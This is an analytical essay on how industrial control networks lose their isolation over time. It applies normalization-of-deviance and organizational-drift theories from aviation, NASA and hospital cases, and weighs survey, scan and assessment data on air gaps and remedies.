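Fear of speaking up is the factor with the most data behind it. Banja cites a 2005 study of more than 1,700 health professionals, who found it "between difficult and impossible" to confront colleagues over problems such as rule-breaking. Much of the evidence for the other factors is published commentary and stories that clinicians told Banja. In one, nurses who took a drug from a locked cart had to have a colleague enter a password to confirm seeing the leftover thrown away. The nurses found this slow and insulting, so they shared their passwords and each entered both. A firewall that requires two people to approve a change could fail in the same way, and its log would still show two approvals. The stories make the factors plausible, but they don't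 show how much each one matters or whether hospitals without these factors avoid the problem.

Banja also changes the concept. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* defines a deviation as an outright violation of a rule, or a departure from it that unreasonably increases the risk to patients. The healthcare staff it describes often know the rule they are breaking, whereas Vaughan's engineers thought they were applying theirs.

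The computer security writer Bruce Schneier applied this version to IT in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016). He reports seeing Banja's factors "again and again in IT", especially in large organisations, and adds that false alarms make a team less diligent. He writes from experience as a practitioner and gives no cases or counts. The point about alarms matters for the calculation above, because a team that ignores alarms notices fewer intrusions. Schneier describes flagrant violations becoming normal although everyone involved knows better. That conflicts with the definition he quotes, in which insiders stop seeing the behaviour as deviant. The definition also mentions people exceeding their own safety rules, so the confusion is understandable. A commenter, AlanS, objected that Vaughan had described no flagrant violations, and quoted a 2002 text in which she suggested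 that the damage might have alarmed NASA if it had all come at once.

Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, makes a similar case for software companies with anecdotes from the author's own career.

Marco Ayala, a specialist in industrial security, presented the idea to people who run control networks in a 2024 talk, *Normalization of Deviance*, at S4, a conference on industrial control security. He later discussed it on McCreight and Leece's podcast episode *Deviance Normalization & Risk Management with Marco Ayala*, which explores how organisations move from first principles to risky undertakings without noticing. The episode's two leading examples, Challenger and the Boeing 737 Max, come from aerospace. Ayala's experience makes him a good judge of whether the description fits control networks, but this is only one expert's judgement.

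The evidence for the theory in control networks consists of a detailed case study from another industry and several experienced people who recognise the pattern. An owner with old change requests could test it more directly. If the theory is right, later requests should cite earlier links more often than they cite the design, and reviewers should refuse fewer requests over the years. If reviewers keep refusing requests at the same rate and links appear without any request, the isolation is decaying for some other reason.

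### Objections

Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find warnings that people ignored. Vaughan made this criticism of the Commission, which heard only the seven of the 15 engineers on the teleconference who had opposed the launch. It also applies to her, since she chose Challenger because it ended badly. Many organisations must have accepted small anomalies and come to no harm, and nobody has counted them. AlanS goes further and argues that what Vaughan describes is deviance only in hindsight, so it is useless to tell people to confront it when they see it.

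Normalization of deviance can be partly identified without hindsight. The designers of the space shuttle's O-ring joints expected no erosion, so an engineer in 1981 could have measured the departure from that expectation without knowing what would happen later. Similarly, an inspector can compare a network with its approved design on any day. The comparison shows how far practice has moved, but not whether the change was a mistake, because a plant that relaxes an excessively strict rule on good evidence goes through the same steps. The difference is whether the evidence could have shown that the change was unsafe. Five years without a reported incident are not good evidence that a network link is safe if nobody read the logs.

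Another objection is that people may disagree about whose standard counts as normal. At NASA, outsiders saw deviance where insiders saw conformity, and the insiders agreed with the outsiders only after the accident. In a plant, the IT department's policy may require monthly updates that the OT department forbids on running controllers, so each department can call the other deviant. For isolation, the best available standard is the design the owner approved before the connection existed, because nobody depended on the link yet. That standard works badly when the design is 30 years old and doesn't mention cellular modems. The owner then has to write a new one, preferably before looking at which links the plant already has.

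The most serious objection to applying Vaughan's theory to networks is that attackers, unlike O-rings, act with intent. O-ring erosion follows physical laws, so past flights are some evidence about the next one if conditions are similar. Attackers choose their targets and prefer to go unnoticed, and a link that was safe for ten years can become dangerous on the day someone publishes a flaw in its software. Vaughan's account of how people form beliefs still largely holds, since network staff can become just as comfortable with a risk, but their beliefs are less reliable.

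The calculation above assumed that a link's risk never changes. Suppose instead that each year a fairly safe link has a 5% chance of becoming a risky one, and that nothing ever makes it safer. After five quiet years, even staff who notice every intrusion should then put the chance that the link is risky at about 37%, compared with 27% in the earlier calculation. However many quiet years follow, the figure never falls below about 23%. To lower it further, they would have to change the link, for example by fixing its software or disconnecting it.

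## Organizational drift

Organizational drift occurs when actual practice slowly moves away from the design or written rules through small steps that each seem reasonable. A plant can lose its isolation this way even if nobody knowingly tolerates an improper connection. Unlike NASA's engineers, who saw the damage to the O-rings, people in a drifting organization may each see only one step or one part of the system.

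### Pressure toward the limit of safe work

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as movement within a space with three limits. Past one limit the company fails financially, past another the staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Within these limits people can do the same job in many ways, and they vary it from day to day. Some of the variation is random, but managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort. Both pressures move the work away from the financial and workload limits, and so usually toward the safety limit.

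Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter the drift, but only while they continued. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin by adapting to it, so he preferred to show them where the limit was and let them practise working near it.

Plants with several layers of protection have a weakness in this model, because weakening one layer has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of intrusion attempts, and faces ten attempts a year. With all three in place, it has a 95% chance of going five years without a break-in. If staff remove one barrier to save trouble, the chance is still about 60%, so they will probably see no consequence. If another department then removes a second barrier, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The risk of removing a barrier therefore depends on what other departments have done to theirs.

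Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Several people in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

### A standard that moves

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, starts from the same pressure but pays more attention to how the approved standard changes. His main example in *Why we need new accident models* is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 jet that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the screw mechanism that moved its tailplane failed. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Each increase after 1985 was at most about 60%, but together they made the interval 3.6 times as long as it was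 that year.

In Dekker's account, the airline could measure the savings from each extension immediately, but nobody could measure the loss of safety. Technicians checked the wear on the screw but did not have to record the readings, so nobody could follow the trend. Skipping a wear check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 the approved schedule allowed about 9,550 hours between checks, so there was nothing to report. An auditor who compares a control network only with last year's approved diagram would miss gradual change in the same way.

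Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule by extending the intervals. But investigators found no evidence on the recovered screw of adequate greasing at the previous service, so an ordinary maintenance failure probably contributed too. The longer interval made that failure much more serious. Missing one service leaves the screw without fresh grease for about 5,100 hours on the 1996 schedule, compared with 600 hours on a 300-hour schedule.

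### Units that change separately

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and controllers in a radar aircraft were responsible for both flights. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, attributed the accident partly to what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

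*Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) summarises how daily practice moves away from written rules. Planners write rules assuming that units depend closely on each other. In daily work the units rarely do, so some rules seem pointless. Each unit adapts those rules but assumes that everyone else still follows the originals. This can go on for years, until an unusual event makes the units depend on each other again and they act on expectations that are no longer true.

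Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several such mismatches in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Under the written orders, fighters had to sweep the no-fly zone before other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. Controllers also passed other aircraft on to the colleague who handled the zone, but not helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near its edge. On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

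The commander of the operation had reason to think that the units were coordinating. He flew with an F-16 squadron, whose briefings included the helicopters' schedules, and assumed that every squadron received them. But that squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron's pilots did not fly low-altitude missions, and their leader had not made the same effort.

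Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, which strengthens the case for local adaptation. But Leveson and colleagues also report that nobody had written a procedure for controlling helicopters in the zone, so controllers had no specific rule to drift from on this point. The lead fighter pilot also skipped steps that the rules of engagement required, so drift is only part of the explanation.

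### Warnings that nobody puts together

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner described how disasters build up slowly. According to *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, he called this build-up an incubation period, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed until an incident exposes them. People may miss the events because a more obvious problem distracts them or because the information is scattered. They may also dismiss complaints from outsiders, rely on outdated precautions or be reluctant to fear the worst.

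Turner's model doesn't require steady pressure in one direction. At Davis-Besse, the company received a regulator's warning about outside connections eleven months before the worm arrived, but the warning never reached the plant's computer engineers. That fits Turner's description even if the plant was no more connected in 2003 than in 2002. Later writers have combined drift with incubation, and *Drifting into failure* (2014) presents drift as an explanation of how incubation happens.

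The theories overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a network boundary:

| Theory | What changes | Why nobody stops it | What an investigator should find at a network boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's incubation period | Unnoticed warnings accumulate | Beliefs and scattered information hide them | Old e-mails, logs or complaints that mentioned the link, in different departments' files |
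| Rasmussen's migration | Work moves toward the limit of safety | Weakening one of several defences has no visible effect | More new links after cuts in staff or budget, and fewer during security campaigns |
| Snook's practical drift | Each unit's practice moves away from the shared rules | Each unit assumes that the others still follow them | Departments that describe their own practice correctly and each other's wrongly |
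| Dekker's drift into failure | The approved standard moves in small steps | Savings are easy to measure and lost safety is not | Approval for nearly every link, and audits that the plant passed |

An investigator can therefore check for practical drift by asking the IT and OT departments separately how the other one handles remote access. If both departments answer correctly, practical drift is a poor explanation, although cost pressure may still have led the plant to add network links.

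### Five decisions over 20 years

A hypothetical water treatment plant has no outside link on opening day, and its design allows only people in the control room to change anything in the control network. A useful measure, which starts at zero, is the number of outsiders who could make changes anyway without exploiting a software flaw.

In year 3, the plant manager approves a link through a firewall because operators sometimes make mistakes when they copy water-quality figures by hand for the regulator. Every night, the historian opens a session over this link and sends the figures to a report server in the office. The manager can see the whole path, because both machines are in one building and the drawing shows everything between them. One path now exists, the design includes it, and no outsiders have access yet.

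**Year 7: a shared login server.** An audit finds that a dismissed employee's password still works on five of the twelve control-room computers. The head of IT arranges for all twelve to check passwords with the company's login server, so that staff can cancel an account everywhere at once. This fixes the weakness, but computers that use the login server also fetch settings and programs from it, which gives the server's four administrators a path to the control-room computers and on to the pumps. The head of IT can see the accounts and the firewall rule, which lets only the control-room computers open a session, but the IT department's diagrams don't show what those computers control. The total is now two paths and four outsiders.

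In year 11, after a bearing fails, the pump manufacturer offers to monitor vibration. Its box reads pump speeds from the control network and sends them out through its own mobile modem. The maintenance manager insists that the box stay off the company's office network, believing that this keeps the plant separate. The manager can see the contract and the monthly reports, but not that 25 of the supplier's engineers can change the box's software remotely, or that the box shares a network switch with the pump controllers. The plant now has three paths into its control network, and 29 outsiders have access.

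In year 15, the company buys a neighbouring utility and replaces two help desks with one in another city. Its 40 staff need to reset passwords and install programs, so the director in charge lets them do this on the login server through a web page. The director can see the expected savings and a list of 1,400 accounts and computers, but the list doesn't mark the twelve control-room computers as different. Nobody has added a cable or a firewall rule. There are still three paths, but the one through the login server is much wider, and the number of outsiders is 69.

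**Year 20: a cloud dashboard.** After a flood keeps managers from reaching the site to check the tank levels, the operations director buys a dashboard that shows the levels on a phone, using figures from the report server. To let staff use their normal passwords, the login server accepts password changes from the cloud service. The director sees only a page of numbers, but ten people at the cloud company can administer accounts. Any of them could reset a help desk worker's password, sign in to the help desk's web page and install a program on a control-room computer. The plant now has four paths and 79 outsiders who could use them.

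Nobody at this plant has knowingly accepted a path that breaks the design, so normalization of deviance doesn't describe what happened. Everyone could truthfully say that their own decision connected nothing new to the pumps, except perhaps the maintenance manager, who thought the box could only read data.

The shared login server weakened the isolation most. If the control room had kept its own login server, run by its own staff, the help desk and the dashboard would have added nobody, and the number in year 20 would be 25. A small early decision mattered a great deal later, which is one of the features of drift that Engineering Ideas' *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker* lists from Dekker's book. The case fits Rasmussen's model less well, because the head of IT was trying to improve security rather than save money or effort.

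An analyst using Turner's model would look for warnings. Suppose that in year 12 one of the supplier's engineers calls to ask why a control-room computer is visible from the box. The maintenance office notes that the box is working and closes the query. The IT department, which might have understood the question, never hears about it.

### Whether drift can be refuted

Investigators usually identify drift after an accident, so the idea shares the hindsight problem of Vaughan's theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, called accident investigations "left censored" because they leave out similar systems that didn't fail. The Alaska 261 investigation has this problem. The airline lengthened the interval for every task in its routine checks, and most parts other than the screw presumably kept working. The same decisions would look like good management if the screw had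 lasted too.

*Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a polemical blog post, makes a similar complaint about a study of the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster in New Zealand. It accuses the study of accepting Dekker's idea without question and then making the event fit. The risk it describes is real. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" to describe how assumptions shape what investigators discover.

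Rasmussen's model is also hard to disprove by pointing to a plant that has stayed isolated for 30 years, because a supporter can say that a good safety culture counteracted the pressure. To test the model, a researcher would have to measure the pressure before knowing the result. For example, if a company cuts staff at three of its six plants, the model predicts that those three will gain more outside links over the next few years than the others.

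It also helps to say in advance what a plant's history would show without drift. Staff might have removed about as many connections as they added, or one large project might have opened the network all at once. The connections might date from when the plant opened, or someone might have added them knowing that the rules forbade it. An owner with dated records could check for each of these.

A plant that starts with no links to other networks can only gain them at first, so having more links in year 20 than on opening day doesn't show that staff tend to add links more often than they remove them. Suppose staff make 20 changes, and each is equally likely to add or remove a link, except that they must add one when there are none to remove. The plant will end up with 3.5 links on average. If each change instead has a three-in-four chance of adding a link, with the same exception, the average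 is about 11. An investigator therefore needs to know how many links staff removed as well as how many they added.

### What researchers have measured

Few studies have followed drift as it happened. In an undergraduate thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, Bisbey (2014) noted the lack of empirical research on Snook's version. According to *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), no published, peer-reviewed evidence supports any proposition of the "New View", the school of safety thinking to which Dekker and Hollnagel belong. That claim is about the whole school, especially whether its ideas reduce accidents. However, there is evidence, mostly from hospitals, that people gradually stop following rules.

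The largest study, on hand-washing, followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, using electronic devices to monitor whether they washed their hands (Washington University in St. Louis, *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*). Staats, Dai and colleagues (2019) found that compliance rose at first and then gradually declined, even with the monitoring still in place. When hospitals stopped monitoring several units, compliance there fell below its original level.

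This supports Rasmussen's claim that a push toward safety works only while it lasts, and suggests that even a continuing push weakens. His model doesn't obviously explain why compliance ended up lower than before. Perhaps staff had come to treat hand-washing as something they did for the monitor.

The same return to old habits occurred in a smaller case that involved no monitoring device. In 2004 the chief anaesthetist at a French military hospital told staff to write down the planned drugs and breathing arrangements the day before each operation. Staff recorded 62% of these items before the rule and 78% just after it. Compliance was still fairly high after six months but had fallen almost to its starting level within a year. Nobody had reminded the staff of the rule, and one senior doctor had never really followed it. This was a single ward, and the rule required extra paperwork whose benefit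 was hard to see. Rules about closing network connections have much the same drawback, so they may well fade at a similar speed.

Both cases measure how well people follow a rule, which is only part of drift. They don't track a changing standard like the one in Dekker's example, or separate changes in several departments that together create a danger. Nobody appears to have measured these changes for network isolation. Wool's firewall audits come closest, but each examined conditions at only one point in time. A proper study would list every path at a group of plants each year for a decade or more, record who approved each change and why, and include plants that never had an incident.

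### Adaptations that help, and attackers

Departing from a written rule can make work safer. Hollnagel argues that most work goes well because people constantly adjust it to conditions the rule writers didn't foresee. The same kind of adjustment occasionally contributes to an accident, so an investigator who studies only accidents will see adjustment as a fault. Hollnagel calls the usual focus on preventing failures Safety-I, and proposes adding Safety-II, which studies why work normally succeeds.

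Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. That may be a fair defence of engineers, but it doesn't refute the point that people adjust how they work, with which Rasmussen largely agreed. He observed that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that employees can strike without stopping work by following every rule. The written rule may also be out of date. PTQ (2026), a trade magazine for the process industries, argues that operators who skip a procedure are often responding rationally to a document that no longer matches the plant.

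An operator at a waterworks might improve the plant's isolation by unplugging the supplier's modem between service visits, even though the manual says to leave it on. A researcher who counted every departure from the manual as drift would record this habit as a problem. Counting the network paths that each change opens or closes avoids this mistake.

An adjustment that helps one unit can mislead another. In Iraq, the F-16 squadron's leader made his own pilots safer by obtaining the helicopter schedules, but this gave the commander a false impression of what the F-15 pilots knew. Similarly, if one plant in a company carefully unplugs its modems, head office may assume that every plant does.

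Hollnagel's argument also works less well for security than for safety. When people adjust how they run a pump, they soon learn something from its behaviour about whether the adjustment was sensible. But a network link can carry reports perfectly every day without anyone at the plant learning whether an intruder could use it.

Attackers also look for the weakest path. Suppose a plant has ten outside paths, nine well guarded and one with a default password. If a fault on the outside network sends a burst of stray traffic down one path at random, the traffic has a one in ten chance of arriving on the badly guarded one. An intruder who tries all ten will find it. Improving the other nine makes accidents less likely without changing this intruder's chances.

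## Whether every isolated network ends up connected

Some engineers believe that isolation always fails in the end. In the best-known version of this view, Byres (2011), in *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale*, calls the air gap between control systems and the rest of the world a myth, and a dangerous one to believe in. (SCADA, or supervisory control and data acquisition, is a common name for control systems that cover a wide area.)

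The claim that every isolated network ends up connected is true as a general law only if four conditions hold. Many networks that their owners think are isolated must have outside links. Those networks must have started out isolated. The pressure to connect must never end, and no control can offset it. The evidence for each condition is weaker than for the one before it.

### Counting the connections

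On 25 May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the national cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a US House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found a control system separate from the business network. He said the two had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

Finding no exceptions among hundreds of sites is strong evidence. If 1% of control networks were separate, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). But McGurk didn't say how the department chose the sites. If companies volunteered, those that had kept their control systems separate may have seen less need for a visit.

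The average also hides differences between sites. If three of 300 sites had 250 connections each, the other 297 averaged fewer than nine. McGurk didn't separate links managers had approved from links nobody had recorded, so his figures show that control networks were connected but not that they had lost their isolation.

Leverett (2011), in *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces*, counted control devices that anyone on the internet could contact. Leverett used Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and stores the replies. Searching two years of stored replies with 29 queries turned up 7,489 devices, more than half of them in the United States. Only 17% of the devices prompted for a login.

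*The last gasp of the industrial air gap* (Leverett, 2012) reported about 12,000 industrial devices and 22,000 building-management systems, a year after the 2011 study. These counts aren't evidence of growth, because Leverett had nearly doubled the number of queries to 52, and a single new query had added about 3,000 devices in the 2011 study.

Leverett's first count gave the number of exposed systems but not the total number in the world, and Leverett conceded that it would be good news for the industry if only 1% were exposed. Some of the systems had gone offline since Shodan saw them, and some may have been demonstration units. Leverett also couldn't tell whether the owners had believed their systems were isolated. The count was meant to disprove the claim that control systems are never on the internet, and it does, but it can't show that they always end up there.

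Newer counts are larger but no easier to interpret. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 devices by searching Shodan for 15 industrial protocols. Some were honeypots, decoys that imitate real controllers to attract intruders and record what they do. Shodan labels only the decoys it recognises, so the labelled number is a minimum. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of roughly 150,000 exposed systems in which about one in five looked like a decoy or was otherwise anomalous. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), nearly 20 million OT-related devices are now visible on the internet. That is almost 300 times Rodda and Mavroudis's figure, so the two teams must have counted different kinds of things.

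Cheek (2026), in *427 or 4 Devices?*, explains how such gaps arise. In August 2026, one search for British devices that use the Modbus protocol returned 427 results and another returned 4. The larger search counted everything that answered a Modbus request. The smaller one counted only certain devices that gave their product name, which Modbus doesn't require. Cheek, who works for a security company, then removed decoys, cloud-hosted systems and 271 genuine routers belonging to one hosting company. Altogether, this removed 45% of the raw British results. Across all the protocols in the study, 564 devices remained, and only 26 of them were controllers.

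Assessors who visit plants can see more than a scanner can. Dragos' *ICS/OT Cybersecurity Year in Review 2022* describes many control networks that their owners believed were fully segmented and that looked so on the diagrams. Dragos analyzed the traffic and found external connections in most of them. This is the most direct evidence that owners are often wrong about their isolation, although the customers chose to pay for an assessment and Dragos sells the tool that found the connections.

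Dragos reported that 81% of its assessments in 2025 found poor segmentation between IT and OT. Some of those sites may still have had a barrier, since Dragos's 2022 review rated a plant "poor" if its only segmentation was a single firewall between the two networks.

### Looking at the same networks twice

McGurk's 11 connections may all date from the day the plants opened, so the count doesn't show that isolation decays. Showing that takes repeated measurements, and the longest public series comes from Dragos, which has reported the same findings from its customer work each year.

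| Year | Share of Dragos's engagements that found undocumented or uncontrolled external connections | Share that found a poor security perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% | 71% |
| 2020 | 33% | 88% |
| 2021 | 70% | 77% |
| 2022 | 53% | 50% |

Neither column shows steady decay. Both end lower than they started, and the figures for external connections vary too much to be explained by slow change inside plants. Dragos plausibly attributes the doubling in 2021 to demand for remote access during the pandemic, but its customers and the work it does for them also differ from year to year. The dataset includes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack, and Dragos ran more than three times as many of these in 2022 as in 2021. Such exercises are unlikely to uncover a forgotten modem, so if Dragos counted them in these percentages, they would have lowered the 2022 figures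 even if no plant had changed.

Some of the industry figures are odd. Among water companies, the share with poor perimeters fell from 100% to 25% in a year, while the share with uncontrolled external connections rose from 75% to 83%. Dragos doesn't say how many water companies it visited. If it had visited 12, two companies would move a figure by 17 points.

A plant can also leave the external-connections column without removing any connections, because the column includes only those that are undocumented or uncontrolled. If an owner documents a supplier's modem and puts it behind a login, security improves but the network is still not isolated.

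Repeated internet scans have similar problems. Palo Alto Networks reports a 332% rise in exposed OT devices and services, which would mean more than four times as many. Some of that rise is probably real, but scans also find more devices when they cover more products, as Leverett's extra query did, and the number of decoys (honeypots) is growing. Cheek cites a study in which the share of visible industrial devices that appeared to be honeypots rose from about 15% in April 2024 to 25% in January 2025. With no change in the number of real devices, the extra honeypots would have raised the total by 13%.

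In 2021, the security company Secura repeated a 2019 national count in the Netherlands, partly to see what had changed. Secura's *Discoverability of Industrial Systems in The Netherlands* explains that the company used its own scans instead of a search engine. This probably gave a better count, but any difference between the two years could come from the change in method.

Better data may already exist. Federal security directives issued after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline require the US pipeline operators subject to them to have their network architecture reviewed at least every two years. The reviews cover the same operators each time, so anonymised results would show whether individual networks gain links, lose them or stay the same.

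### Whether the pressure to connect ever lets up

Byres rests his case on the files that plants constantly need to bring in, but that need varies a great deal.

An engineer who commented on a Tofino Security blog post described a control system that ran on two old Windows NT computers and had needed only one change in several years, an adjustment to the range of one measuring point after somebody replaced an instrument. Staff backed it up onto new, blank CDs. The computers had USB ports, but Windows NT had no drivers for them. The hardest part was finding replacement machines that would run the old software.

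While writing this up, the engineer realised that the system wasn't isolated. A serial cable ran from the controllers to a device on the corporate network so that the site's records could include plant data. This left the controllers with no air gap, although the computers had a reasonable one. There was almost no pressure left to bring data in, but the site still needed to get data out. A one-way gateway, with a program on the plant side to poll the controllers, could have met that need without letting the corporate network send them commands.

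Being connected itself creates some of the need for updates. Byres gives the example of a flaw in the program that staff use to read manuals. The flaw is urgent to fix on a computer that opens files from e-mail, but much less urgent on one that opens the same 40 manuals every year.

Other facilities were never isolated. Dragos found uncontrolled external connections at 75% of renewable-energy operators, compared with 38% across the electricity industry. Wind and solar farms often have few or no staff on site, so they need remote connections from the start.

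Regulation can also reduce outside connections, because managers who must list them for a regulator have a reason to remove some. Among Dragos's oil and gas customers, the share with uncontrolled external connections fell from 77% in 2021 to 31% in 2022, and the company thinks the pipeline directives were the likely reason. In manufacturing the share barely changed, from 80% to 82%. The comparison is rough, because the share also fell in the electricity industry, from 60% to 38%, and a different mix of customers may explain part of every change.

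An isolated network may never be connected, even under constant pressure to connect it, because the plant may close first. If the chance of gaining an unplanned link is 2% a year, a plant has a 55% chance of gaining at least one over 40 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 4%. Nobody has measured the rate. McGurk's evidence suggests it was high at the companies his department assessed, if their networks had ever been separate.

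### What cutting the cable buys

Byres concludes that owners should give up on the air gap and manage the connections instead, because data that people carry by hand is harder to monitor. His example is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who carried military and diplomatic files out on a CD. Manning took 251,287 documents, and Byres argues that sending them over a network would have left much clearer traces. He also doubts that rules can stop people from carrying files. If a plant is down and a remote expert could get it running sooner, he expects the expert to get access 99% of the time.

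Byres' point about human behaviour is hard to dispute, and it matches the hypothetical night at the waterworks when the plant manager agreed to anything that would get the pumps running. But his comparison is lopsided because it sets a monitored network against an unmanaged air gap. Dragos estimates that few owners monitor their networks as closely as this assumes, and without monitoring, a cable leaves no more useful a trace than a CD does.

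Intruders also often get in through managed connections. According to Dragos, 73% of the incidents it has ever handled involved stolen credentials for a virtual private network or for a jump host, the server that remote users must pass through. Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year* reports that half of the incidents in Christopher's 2025 survey began with unauthorised outside access, often through suppliers' remote maintenance. These figures show that an intruder can get in through a link that has a login and a business case. They don't show that remote access makes intrusion more likely than a USB stick would, because most plants now have remote access and an intruder will use whatever is there.

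Byres asks what an air gap adds if staff already manage USB sticks and laptops well. Mainly, it prevents an outside intruder from working interactively. Slammer, which reached the Davis-Besse plant over a consultant's line, spread by sending itself to random addresses, so it could not have crossed an air gap that way. Stuxnet did cross on USB sticks, but its makers had to prepare every step in advance, which took the resources of a state. An air gap therefore stops most careless or opportunistic attacks and some skilled ones.

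Paul Ferguson, a security researcher at Trend Micro, made roughly this case. Byres first quoted him as a defender of air gaps and then, in the Tofino Security post, as someone who had changed his mind and now thought physical separation unworkable. But in a comment on Byres (2011), *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, Ferguson agreed only that air gaps often aren't workable for businesses. He maintained that a gap removes most of the threat, and called it "disingenuous" to say that nobody could build one.

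Manufacturers have moved toward Byres's view. In June 2011 Siemens advised customers to isolate a vulnerable controller with an air gap, but it dropped the advice a few months later. Byres points out that the companies giving such advice were also advertising how smoothly their office and plant products work together. Selling connected products also gives them a commercial reason to call the air gap obsolete. Byres had a commercial reason too when he worked for a company that sold industrial firewalls.

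An anonymous commenter on the same post wrote that air gaps are so expensive to build and maintain that organisations keep them for their most sensitive information, and few security people ever see one. If so, a consultant who has never seen a working air gap may simply not have had customers who use them, which makes the consultant's experience weak evidence that working air gaps don't exist.

Most of the cost of keeping a network isolated is labour. A plant that patches 60 computers by hand each month, at 20 minutes a machine plus four hours to fetch, scan and carry the files, would spend 24 hours a month on it, or about a sixth of one person's working time. Watching for intruders takes far more labour. Keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time staff. Ten connected plants can share one monitoring centre at half a post each, but a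 completely isolated plant has to pay for all five staff itself or go without round-the-clock monitoring.

A one-way gateway removes most of that second drawback, because the plant can send its logs to a shared centre without receiving anything back. When the centre's staff see something wrong, they have to telephone the plant, which is slower than intervening themselves.

Connecting a plant doesn't guarantee that anyone patches it, either. Dragos' *2023 Year in Review* reports that half of the unpatched flaws its sensors detected on the networks of customers who share data with it dated from 2016 and 2017. Patches for them had been available for six or seven years. Dragos warns that its sensors detect some kinds of flaw better than others, but Rodda and Mavroudis also found critical flaws that owners had left open for years on devices directly on the internet. An owner who plans to give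 up an air gap to get faster patching should first check how quickly the company patches the plants it has already connected.

### Remedies that wear out

A control can offset the pressure to connect without blocking every new link. Suppose unplanned paths appear at random, λ of them a year on average, and each stays open for m years on average. The share of the time in which at least one is open is

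1 − e^(−λm).

If an unplanned path appears every two years on average and lasts five years, the network has at least one open 92% of the time. If staff find and close each path within a month on average, that falls to 4%. The network has lost its isolation in both cases, but an intruder has far less time to use a path in the second. Most remedies make new paths rarer or close them sooner, and all of these depend on people who can lose interest.

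| Remedy | Driver it acts on | How the remedy itself decays |
|---|---|---|
| One-way gateway | Demand for plant data outside the plant | Staff add an ordinary link beside it to bring in updates or settings |
| Rules that expire by default | Temporary connections that nobody closes | Administrators renew rules by reflex or set the date decades ahead |
| Business case for each link | Forgotten reasons and easy approvals | Applicants copy the last successful case |
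| Traffic monitoring | Undocumented links and links that widen | Staff ignore alarms, and new parts of the network lie outside its view |
| Physical inspection | Modems and cables that bypass the firewall | Inspectors check what is on the drawing and skip locked cabinets |
| Repeated testing | Quiet years that staff mistake for safety | The owner narrows the test to what passed last time |

A one-way gateway is the hardest of these to weaken by accident, but it doesn't remove the need to bring data in. Another commenter on the Tofino Security post joined a project whose rules forbade any link between the plant and the business network. The planners had forgotten that the business would want plant data and the plant would need updates. Data diodes let the business receive plant data, but the updates still needed a separate route.

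Rules that expire by default work best when there are few of them. A plant with 40 supplier rules that each last 90 days has to process about 160 renewals a year, or three a week, and after some months the administrator will probably approve them without reading them. Longer periods for low-risk links would leave time to review the others properly. An expiry date on the firewall also may not close an outbound connection opened by a supplier's remote-access product. In one search, Dragos found nine different remote-access products in most of the environments it examined. It recommends having fewer products and allowing access only on request.

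Dragos advises owners to justify every rule that lets traffic through. But written justifications didn't prevent the normalization of deviance at NASA, because engineers judged each flight against earlier ones. Requiring applicants to compare each requested rule with the original network design would make the same drift harder.

Monitoring finds links that nobody thought to ask about. When Dragos reviewed pipeline companies, it often found good monitoring at the control centre and almost none at remote terminals and pump stations. Capturing traffic at those remote sites was difficult, but 30% of the time it revealed unknown or uncontrolled external connections. Someone also has to notice when an intruder uses a link. In 56% of the penetration tests that Dragos reported for 2025, its testers misused tools already on the customer's systems without setting off an alarm.

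Physical inspection is the best way to find a cellular modem, because scans from outside miss many of them. A router with a SIM card has an address that belongs to the mobile carrier, so an owner who scans only the company's own addresses won't find it. Scanning services miss many too. Of 67 routers that one service had found on British mobile networks, 61 were absent from the service that Cheek mainly used, possibly because their connections are intermittent. Cheek adds that the operator often doesn't know such a device is reachable, because a contractor installed it and nobody entered it in the inventory. Asking contractors which SIM cards they have supplied would identify some of these devices and take only a few telephone calls.

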